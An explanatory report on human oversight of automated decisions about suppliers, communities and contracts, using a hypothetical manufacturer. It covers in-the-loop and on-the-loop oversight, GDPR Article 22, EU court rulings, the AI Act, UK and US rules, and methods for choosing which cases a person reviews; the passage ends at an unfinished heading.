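# Human oversight of automated decisions about suppliers, communities and contracts

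## What human oversight of automated decisions means

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to watch what software decides or recommends, judge the results, and step in when they are wrong. Companies and public bodies now use such software to choose suppliers, end contracts, allocate aid and assess building projects. Some of it uses artificial intelligence (AI), and some applies rules that a programmer wrote years ago. Organisations often respond to worries about the software by promising that a human will be involved, but this promise is vague because it could mean an expert who spends a day on one case or a clerk who clicks "approve" on four hundred in a morning.

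### A manufacturer and its 2,000 suppliers

A hypothetical pump manufacturer buys parts from 2,000 suppliers and uses software for three jobs. Every night the software rates each supplier from 0 to 100, using delivery records, defect counts, prices, company accounts and news reports, and any supplier that falls below 40 can no longer bid for new orders. Once a month it recommends which supply contracts the manufacturer should end. It also compares forty possible sites for a planned new plant on land price, labour, transport and water, and recommends three. In the field's terms, the manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, and the company that built and sold the software is the provider.

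One supplier, a family foundry that casts pump housings, earns 60% of its revenue from the manufacturer. Overnight its rating falls from 71 to 38, and it is blocked from new orders. This is a supplier impact, an effect on a firm's chance to win or keep business. It affects the owners first, then their employees and the firms that sell to the foundry. If the manufacturer then ends the contract, there is also a contractual impact, a change in what the two sides owe each other, such as notice, payment for castings already made, or the return of tooling. Ending the contract also exposes the manufacturer to some of the risk, since it may owe damages if its grounds turn out to be false.

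Social impacts extend to people who have not signed any contract. If the foundry lays off thirty workers, their families and the shops in town are affected too. The new plant will bring its neighbours jobs, lorry traffic and higher rents. An environmental impact is a change to air, water, land or wildlife. If the plant draws its water from a river, it harms farmers downstream and may also harm people who are not yet born.

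These groups differ greatly in how much they know about the decision and how easily they can challenge it. The foundry gets a letter and can cite its contract, but a farmer downstream may never learn that software drew up the shortlist of sites.

### Decisions, recommendations and oversight

An automated decision is a decision that software makes without a person's real involvement, whether or not the software uses AI. The nightly block on suppliers below 40 is one, because nobody reviews it before it takes effect. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, draft guidance from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, defines "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. The guidance is about decisions on people, but under the same definition the foundry's rating of 38 would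 itself be a decision, even before anyone does anything about the contract.

Decision support is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who formally decides. The monthly list of contracts and the shortlist of sites are both examples. In practice, the software may make part of the decision. When a director picks one site from a shortlist of three, the software has already eliminated the other thirty-seven. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that recommendations from such tools often rest on a series of intermediate steps the system has already taken, including choosing what data to treat as relevant.

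Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it. When this happens, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers the decision effectively automated, even though a person signed it. It advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own.

The EDPS defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The definition draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which mentions several ways to intervene: stepping in while the system operates, reversing a faulty decision, or adjusting the system's parameters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate. Someone has to be assigned the task and trained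 for it, so a buyer who happens to notice an odd rating is not yet an overseer. The paper also observes that several people may share the work. At the manufacturer, a buyer might check individual notices while an engineer follows the ratings over months and a compliance officer compares the whole practice with the company's contracts.

The two groups of researchers share members but define the limits of oversight differently. Sterz and colleagues exclude monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions from oversight proper. Gaube and colleagues include retraining or redesigning the system among the possible interventions. The wider view suits the manufacturer better. If the software misreads a new customs code and marks down 150 importers, a buyer who sees four of them is unlikely to spot the pattern, but an engineer who follows the totals probably will.

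Both groups hold that oversight is meant to reduce risk, and Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, such as when a new supplier has no records to rate. In error detection, the person looks for wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This requires the buyer to accept good recommendations as well as reject bad ones, because overruling sound advice adds new errors.

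Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* uses a similar test of whether the person can really influence the decision before it applies or merely rubber-stamps it.

### Three points at which a person can act

A person can act before a decision takes effect, which is the best time for the foundry. A buyer reads the recommendation to end its contract, calls the foundry, learns that a flooded road caused the late deliveries, and rejects the recommendation. The foundry keeps its contract, and the check takes only an hour. But the manufacturer bought the software to save that time, and with 2,000 suppliers, such checks would take many hours.

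A supervisor can also act while the system runs, watching the ratings as they arrive and halting them if necessary. If 300 suppliers drop below 40 because a data feed has broken, she can suspend the block on new orders until someone repairs the feed. Because she is watching many decisions at once, she can easily spot a large fault but may miss a single unjust rating. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect, but that is true only if the supervisor acts quickly enough.

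The last opportunity comes after someone complains. The foundry writes to the manufacturer and a person reopens the case. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers this stage at length, with headings on how people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest a decision. The reviewer now has the foundry's own account, which the software lacked, but the contract and the thirty jobs may be gone by then. People are also not always aware that a system has made a decision affecting them, so some, like the farmer downstream, don't know they have anything to complain about. An organisation can audit or sample past decisions without waiting for a complaint, although the harm may already have happened in those cases too.

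Researchers more often divide oversight by the stages of a system's life. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), for example, distinguishes design time, run time and inspection time. Dividing oversight by the stages of a decision instead keeps the affected party in view, because the foundry knows whether anyone phoned before the letter came but knows nothing about how the software was designed.

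### In the loop or on the loop

A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, and on the loop when decisions take effect by default while a person watches and can intervene.

If the buyer is in the loop, notices ending contracts wait for her approval, so none goes out while she is on holiday for a fortnight. If she is on the loop, the software sends each notice after 48 hours unless she cancels it, so the foundry loses its contract before she returns. Her screen may look the same under both arrangements.

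Many writers use the terms more loosely. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, quotes the EU's guidelines as defining human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". This definition requires only the ability to intervene, so the buyer with a 48-hour window would count as in the loop even though the notices go out without her approval.

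In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define two kinds of human involvement in a decision process. A person is in the loop if and only if no run of the process can effectively generate a decision without that person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if every default run, meaning one in which no outsider intervenes, generates a decision, but the person could intervene to prevent, modify or override that decision or the process itself. They call this involvement corrective and compare the person to a switch.

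Older classifications tend not to mark the break between requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this as one more step, but at level 6 a decision about the foundry takes effect if nobody is paying attention, whereas at level 5 it does not.

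A supervisor who watches and chooses not to intervene is still in the loop if the notice needs her sign-off, however routine the signature. If it doesn't, her silence doesn't change the outcome, but she still matters because she would have stopped a bad notice. If she cancels the foundry's notice, she becomes necessary to that result, because the foundry keeps its contract through her decision, while the other suppliers' cases proceed without her.

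Baum and Laux then divide corrective involvement by its timing. In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before an individual decision takes effect, however much time passes first. If notices go out automatically every Friday and a manager can go through the batch on Thursday, her involvement is synchronous with a delay. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews past operations and changes how the system will behave in future. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits before the system acts. Unlike in ordinary design, the person can also revise those limits after seeing how the system performs.

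| Arrangement at the manufacturer | What happens if the person does nothing | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer must approve each notice ending a contract | No notice goes out | In the loop |
| Notices go out after 48 hours unless a buyer cancels them | The notice goes out | On the loop, synchronous |
| An engineer studies each quarter's ratings and can change the formula | The old formula stays in use | On the loop, asynchronous |
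| A director can bar any site near a drinking-water source, and revisits the rule every year | The software may shortlist such a site | On the loop, anticipatory |
| Nobody checks the block on suppliers below 40 | The block takes effect | None: an automated decision |

One company can use all five arrangements at once, so a claim that "the system has a human in the loop" means little until someone specifies which decision it refers to.

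The anticipatory mode has attracted interest because of AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own and may act too fast for anyone to follow. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), people then supervise mainly before the agent acts, by specifying the task, and afterwards, by inspecting the result and refining the instructions.

Complaints fit the scheme badly. A reviewer who restores the foundry's contract a month after the notice acts too late for the synchronous mode, but her involvement isn't asynchronous either, because she is changing a past decision rather than shaping future ones. The boundary of the process could be redrawn to include the appeal, but it seems simpler to accept that Baum and Laux were describing systems in operation and to keep the complaint as a separate point of intervention.

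### In the loop without providing oversight

Baum and Laux conclude that a person can be in the loop and still provide no oversight. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and can consciously monitor the process and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. This role lies outside the process, whereas the buyer who must approve every notice is part of it. If she approves them all without thinking, the manufacturer has a human in the loop but no check on its software. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, which Baum co-wrote, likewise say that a checkpoint people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

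Few people would defend rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux's further claim, that even a careful approver is not an overseer in her capacity as approver, is harder to accept and is partly a matter of definition. They say that they are proposing a usage and have not surveyed the existing ones. Most people would say that a buyer who reads the file, calls the foundry and refuses to sign has overseen the software, and she appears to meet the EDPS's definition too. Baum and Laux can reply that she holds two roles at once, one inside the process and one outside it. The distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the vocabulary, because a manufacturer cannot learn from the number of approvals whether anybody checked.

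They also suggest that a capable watcher on the loop may give better oversight than a perfunctory approver in the loop. That is plausible, but it compares a good version of one arrangement with a bad version of the other. A buyer who approves notices without reading them lets through the same mistakes as one who never opens the list of pending notices. The arrangements differ when the buyer is ill or has more cases than she can handle. If the notice needs her approval, it waits and the foundry keeps its contract for now, but if she has to step in to stop it, it goes out. This is a reason to prefer requiring approval when a decision is hard to undo, as with a plant on a river, provided that the approver thinks before approving.

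Holding both roles is awkward for the buyer, because she has to keep the monthly list moving and also question it. The source of her judgement matters too. A buyer who has visited the foundry can form a view of it without the software, a relationship Baum and Laux call complementary. A buyer who has only ever known the 2,000 suppliers as numbers on a dashboard is closer to what they call hybrid, because she could not have reached the same judgement without relying on how the system represents the world. The difference is one of degree, and her check becomes less independent as she gets closer to the hybrid end.

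Baum and Laux offer two remedies for when the manufacturer has nobody else to ask. It can have a separate person at a higher level, who has no monthly list to clear, review the pattern of decisions. Or it can design the software to reveal disagreement, for instance by showing the buyer that a recent factory inspection contradicts the rating she is about to accept.

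## When the law requires a person to decide or review

The pump manufacturer can choose among these arrangements unless a law requires a particular one. In the European Union (EU), two laws may do so. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people whose data an organisation uses, and its Article 22 restricts decisions about them that no human has really made. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products. It lists high-risk uses and requires human oversight of AI systems with those uses. Both laws deal mainly with people such as borrowers, job applicants and benefit claimants, so they do not apply neatly to suppliers.

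Another supplier, a self-employed pattern maker, helps illustrate Article 22. She carves the wooden models from which foundries make their moulds. She has no company, trades under her own name and sells nearly everything she makes to the manufacturer. On the night the foundry's rating falls to 38, hers falls to 35, and the software blocks her from new orders too.

### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. These conditions form a sequence of tests, and the article does not apply to a decision that fails an early one.

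The decision must concern an individual. The GDPR protects data subjects, meaning identified or identifiable living people, and its preamble excludes data about companies, including their names and contact details. The pattern maker is a data subject, but if the family runs the foundry as a limited company, the foundry cannot rely on the GDPR, even though thirty jobs are at stake.

For Article 22 to apply, the decision must also be solely automated. The pattern maker's case meets this condition because nobody looked at her rating before the block took effect. In guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that only meaningful review counts. A buyer who is in the loop and reads the file therefore takes the decision outside Article 22. The 48-hour window is harder to classify. If the buyer opened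 the file and let the notice go, a person was arguably involved, but if she was on holiday, the decision was solely automated, even if the company's procedures call for human review.

The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Ending a contract has a legal effect because it changes what the two sides owe each other. Being shut out of new orders may not have a legal effect, but it can still be similarly significant. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The factors in the 2018 guidelines include whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. The pattern maker loses most of her income, so the effect on her is clearly significant enough. The effect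 on a sole trader who sells the manufacturer 2% of his output probably is not.

A decision that meets all these tests is still lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. No law authorises the manufacturer's block. Consent must be free, and someone who depends on a single customer can hardly refuse. That leaves the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be necessary. Under the guidelines, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well, though volume can make human involvement impractical, for instance when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a job. The manufacturer has 2,000 suppliers, and if twenty or thirty drop below 40 in an ordinary month, a buyer could read their files. On that reading, the block on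 the pattern maker is unlawful until the manufacturer has a person review it.

If the contract or consent exception did apply, the manufacturer would have to provide safeguards, including at least the right for her to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, are subject to further limits.

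Under Article 22, a person can therefore become involved at two points. If no exception applies, someone must take part before the decision takes effect. If the contract or consent exception applies, the software may decide first, and a person reviews the decision only if the pattern maker asks. The later review costs the manufacturer far less, which is why so much of the current argument is about how broad the contract exception should be.

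The phrase "right not to be subject to" in Article 22 of the GDPR left some doubt about whether a person had to object before the article protected them. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in December 2023, when it described the article as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

### Scores that others rely on

The case that settled this question concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether a person will repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had refused the loan.

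The Court disagreed, holding in SCHUFA (C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't have one, while the agency that had it wouldn't have to provide it.

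Suppose the manufacturer buys its ratings from an outside firm, and its buyers nearly always drop a supplier rated below 40. Under SCHUFA, the rating firm has made an Article 22 decision about the pattern maker, even if a buyer signs the notice. The firm needs to rely on one of the article's exceptions and may have to offer her human intervention. Its staff can correct her rating but cannot restore her orders, so she still needs someone at the manufacturer to reopen the case.

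The Court did not say how much a buyer must rely on ratings to draw "strongly" on them. A buyer who rejects every third recommendation probably does not, while one who rejects one in two hundred probably does. But the override rate alone is not enough to decide this, because a careful buyer would also seldom overrule ratings that were nearly always right.

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies when the manufacturer calculates the ratings itself. The gap that worried the judges is smaller in that case, because the same company calculates the score and makes the final decision. It seems better to ask the older question of whether the buyer was really involved in the decision.

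Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns what a person can learn about how an automated decision was made. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit check had found her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that the organisation must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. It cannot just hand over a complicated formula, but it may be able to comply by showing how far different data would have changed the outcome.

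A useful explanation might tell the pattern maker that six late deliveries lowered her score by 30 points, and that with only two it would have stayed above 40. She could then reply that a flooded road had delayed four of them. If the rating firm objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs her interest in the explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

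The entitlement is certain only for decisions that Article 22 covers. If the manufacturer has a competent buyer make the real decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the manufacturer may owe the pattern maker a less detailed account of the rating the buyer used. The AI Act partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, but only for systems on its high-risk list.

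### The AI Act's high-risk list

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices and lifts do. Or its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designs and markets it, may appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system have duties, including human oversight under Articles 14 and 26.

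Article 6 exempts systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, or only prepare an assessment. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt. Profiling means automatically using someone's data to evaluate things such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 reject the idea that human involvement removes high-risk status. A seller of recruitment software therefore could not use the exemption simply by arguing that its product is preparatory because a manager makes the decision. The structure of the Act supports the guidelines. The provider fixes the intended purpose before any customer appoints a reviewer, so the status cannot easily depend on how a customer organises its staff. More importantly, oversight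 is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. If appointing an overseer removed the status, it would also remove the duty to appoint one.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict a decision if a person really takes part in it. The AI Act still applies to a listed system when a person is involved, and it also regulates that person's work. An employer that uses a listed system to screen freelancers could therefore avoid Article 22's restriction by having a manager read every file, but it would still need trained oversight staff under the AI Act.

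The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under its proposal, the start would depend on when standards and other support for companies were ready. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, preferred fixed dates. They chose 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) confirms both dates and reports that the law entered into force on 27 July.

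Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main general rule in EU law that can require a company to involve a person in a decision. Some systems will avoid the AI Act's duties for longer, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market before its start date unless their design changes significantly.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The Digital Omnibus's separate proposal to amend the GDPR has moved more slowly. The Commission wanted to rewrite the opening of Article 22 so that it no longer gives a right. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which allows a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing only if one of the three existing exceptions applies. The wording also adds a phrase to the contract exception, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise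 than by solely automated means".

EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argued that the Commission was abandoning a general ban in order to make automated decisions easier.

The new form alone changes little logically, because "You may do this only in three cases" forbids the same things as "people have a right not to suffer this except in three cases". But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permissions more generously, so the worry about form has some basis.

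The added phrase about contracts would matter more to the pattern maker. At present she can argue that the automated block was unnecessary because a buyer had time to read her file. That argument would fail under the Commission's wording. Every contract requires a decision about whether to make it, so if the availability of a human no longer counts, a company could describe almost any such decision as necessary.

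The Commission presents the change as a clarification that gives companies legal certainty. This argument has some merit, because the present test is vague about how many cases are too many for human review, and two companies with similar workloads could get different answers from two national authorities. The Commission's text would also have kept the safeguards. A company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The pattern maker could still demand human intervention and contest the result, but only after the block, and only if she knew she could ask.

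Another amendment affects the access requests a supplier uses to learn the logic of a decision about her. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who "abuse" their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Under that wording, a company might be able to refuse a supplier who asks how her rating works because she wants her orders back. The Council's February text instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), gives as one example a request intended to adversely affect court proceedings. A company facing a lawsuit from a supplier it dropped would surely try to use that example to refuse her request.

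The government holding the Council's rotating presidency drafts the Council's compromise texts, which have shifted several times on Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the Cypriot presidency's February draft, which it read as dropping the changes to the article's structure. The May draft rewrote the article after all, but restored the data subject's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It also kept human intervention, the chance to give a view and the right to contest as safeguards for the contract and consent exceptions.

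The explanatory part of the May draft is less reassuring because it still appears to accept that a company may automate a contract decision that a human could have made. If that idea survives, the pattern maker will again have a provision worded as a right, but she will still lose her best argument about necessity.

The presidency sent a draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), to the member states' ambassadors on 22 June. It notes that EU leaders wanted all the pending simplification packages agreed before the end of 2026. Ireland took over the presidency in July. Its further drafts are dated 3 September and 2 October, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*. On 21 October the member states agreed their position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

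Accounts of the agreed mandate focus on matters other than Article 22. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, highlights that the mandate keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which determines whether Article 22 can apply to anyone. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, describes the changes to access requests, research and the reporting of data breaches. Its section on the GDPR does not mention Article 22. That could mean that the mandate changes little in that article, or that most clients are more interested in the rules on cookies.

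The mandate is not law either. Negotiations start once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions reach a deal, the original Article 22 and the Court's reading of it apply. A company that automates its contract decisions now in the hope of a looser rule risks a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaching data subjects' rights.

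### Britain and the US government

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A company may now use software alone to make significant decisions about people without relying on one of the three exceptions, provided it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

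If the manufacturer were British, it could therefore keep its nightly block on the pattern maker, as long as it told her about the block and gave her an effective way to have a person review it. In the EU, a person would have to review the block before it took effect.

The British Act is more explicit about what human involvement means. A decision is solely automated if nobody has had "meaningful" involvement in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful, which could usefully make the test more precise but could also allow a future government to count a token check as meaningful.

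The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but it does have rules for the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and ensure suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

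"Principal basis" covers more decisions than "solely". An agency cannot avoid the memorandum's requirements by having an official sign off on each output, because a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. On this point the memorandum resembles the AI Act and the Commission's draft guidelines. The memorandum's definition of high-impact AI also includes effects on an entity's access to government resources or services, so an agency's use of AI to exclude small firms from a programme could be high-impact even if no individual had applied.

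The memorandum is also weaker because it binds agencies but not private companies, officials can waive its requirements, and a later administration can withdraw it without Congress's approval. A supplier who thinks an agency has ignored the memorandum cannot sue under it and would need another ground, such as procurement law.

| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers it | Does human involvement switch it off? |
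|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data under EU law | A solely automated decision about an individual with legal or similarly significant effects | Usually, if it is meaningful; SCHUFA limits this for scores from third parties |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | A use on the high-risk list, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that use personal data under UK law | Much the same decisions as in the EU, but mostly permitted with safeguards | Yes, if it is meaningful |
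| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | No |

### What falls outside

The same software blocked the foundry and the pattern maker on the same night. In the EU, the pattern maker can insist on a human decision, demand an explanation and complain to a public authority. The foundry has none of these rights under the GDPR, although more people depend on it. It has to rely on its contract, on commercial law or, if it sells through an online platform, on the EU's rules for platforms' business users, most of which the Digital Omnibus would repeal.

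In small firms, it can be hard to separate the owner from the company. If the software marks the foundry down because its owner once missed payments on a personal loan, the manufacturer is using the owner's personal data, and he can ask to see it and have errors corrected. Article 22 is still hard to apply because the decision was about the company. He could argue that losing 60% of the foundry's revenue significantly affects him too, and his argument would be stronger if he had personally guaranteed its debts. The thirty workers have an even weaker claim. They may lose their jobs because of the manufacturer's decision, but the software rated their employer and may not have held any data about them.

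Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the monthly list of contracts to end only when the buyer approves a recommendation about a sole trader without investigating it. Ending a contract has a legal effect, so there is no need to assess how serious the consequences are. For the companies on the list, which are presumably most of the 2,000, the GDPR does not require her to review the recommendations.

The AI Act doesn't close this gap. Annex III has no entry for choosing or rating suppliers. Its entry on credit covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it might include software that judges the pattern maker's finances, but not the same software applied to the foundry. The entry on employment extends to "access to self-employment" and to work-related contracts, so it could cover a tool that selects or monitors individual freelancers. A system that scores companies on price, defects and punctuality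 falls outside both entries. The manufacturer could run it after December 2027 without appointing anyone to oversee it, even if its scores put suppliers out of business.

A provider may sell a single product that handles both companies and individual contractors. A cautious provider would treat the whole product as high-risk. Others will probably write "for use with companies only" in the instructions and leave the deployer responsible for any other use.

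These rules cover the shortlist of sites for the new plant least of all. Choosing three sites out of forty is not a decision about an individual, even though the plant may change the lives of everyone nearby, so no neighbour could use Article 22 to demand that a person review the thirty-seven rejected sites. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, but it has no entry for software that recommends where to build a factory that will draw on the same water.

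Neighbours who have no claim under Article 22 do not gain one by acting together. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain on behalf of data subjects, and consumer groups can bring some claims for many people at once, but these procedures enforce rights that the individuals already hold. The farmer downstream has to rely on planning and environmental law, where the duty to consult him depends on what the manufacturer wants to build, not on whether software chose the site.

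## How cases reach a reviewer and what the reviewer needs

Someone has to decide which cases a person will review, whether a law requires the review or a company chooses it. The pump manufacturer's software produces 2,000 ratings a night, and a buyer who spent twelve minutes on each would need 400 hours to read them all. She can read every case only where there are few, as on the monthly list of contracts to end. For the rest, the manufacturer has to select cases for her to read, and every method of selection misses some errors.

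### Choosing the cases

A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, usually recommends that a person review every case in high-risk uses, even when there are many. In principle this leaves nothing out, but a hurried reviewer overlooks things. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

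A company can instead review only decisions above a certain value or level of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends putting a person in the loop above a set value or where a decision affects vulnerable people. Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer must approve any notice that ends a contract worth over 100,000 euros a year. The self-employed pattern maker earns 40,000 euros a year from the manufacturer, nearly her whole income, so her notice goes out without review. The buyer does carefully review a notice ending a multinational's larger contract for bolts, though the loss would barely affect the multinational. A threshold based on the supplier's dependence would protect the pattern maker better, but the manufacturer may not know how much else she earns. Thresholds also miss small errors that add up, such as a fault that costs 500 suppliers 2,000 euros each,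 or a million euros in total.

Another method is to send a person the cases about which the software is least certain. Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and if the errors cluster among the low scores, a reviewer can find most of them by checking a small number of cases. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer uncertain cases by default. A system can register high uncertainty and still proceed, unless its designers built in a way to refer the case to a person.

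The amount of human review needed depends on how easily wrong outputs can be told apart from right ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, which ask, for example, whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. For each agent, the researchers looked for the policy that met a reliability target with the least human review, then tested it on held-back cases. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference that a buyer comparing accuracy alone would have missed. The method assumes a level of reviewer performance, which a real clinic would have to check.

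Confidence thresholds can also be arbitrary. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups that an organisation might reasonably choose. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yet a rule sending every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Part of this difference may come from how the scores were extracted, since in some set-ups the score could come from a point before the model's final answer. The scores were also not calibrated, so a score of 0.99 did not mean that the model was right 99% of the time.

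Confident errors never reach the reviewer under this method. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed on an answer that differed from the human coders' on 191 questions, about 16% of the total. An organisation that reviewed only the questions on which the set-ups differed would have missed them all. The foundry's rating of 38 is probably a confident error too. The software has accurate records of the late deliveries but no record of the flooded road, so nothing in its data would lower its confidence.

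Sterz and colleagues mention a more careful technique, conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that has a chosen probability, say 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This improves accuracy for some tasks. But the guarantee holds on average, so up to one set in twenty can still lack the right answer, and some of those sets will contain a single wrong answer, which the system will act on.

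A company can also reserve review for decisions that are hard to undo. AESIA cites this difficulty as its reason for advising against arrangements in which people step in only afterwards. Choosing a site for the new plant is clearly hard to undo. The nightly block on orders can become so. A buyer can lift it the next morning, but if it lasts six weeks and the foundry's bank calls in its loan, lifting it will achieve little. The manufacturer could therefore require a person to review any block that has lasted a week.

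Random samples are the best way to estimate how often the software is wrong, because they don't depend on anyone's guess about where the errors are. They can also turn up errors that the software made with high confidence and that nobody flagged. They do little for an individual supplier, because a buyer who reads 5% of cases will probably never see that supplier's case. They also often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in a thousand, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no example of it.

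Sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, but the manufacturer could hold a random tenth of its notices for a day and have a buyer read them before they go out. The EDPS recommends sampling across different groups, sampling more heavily where the risk is high or confidence is low, and using the findings to correct the system and train its operators.

### When review pays

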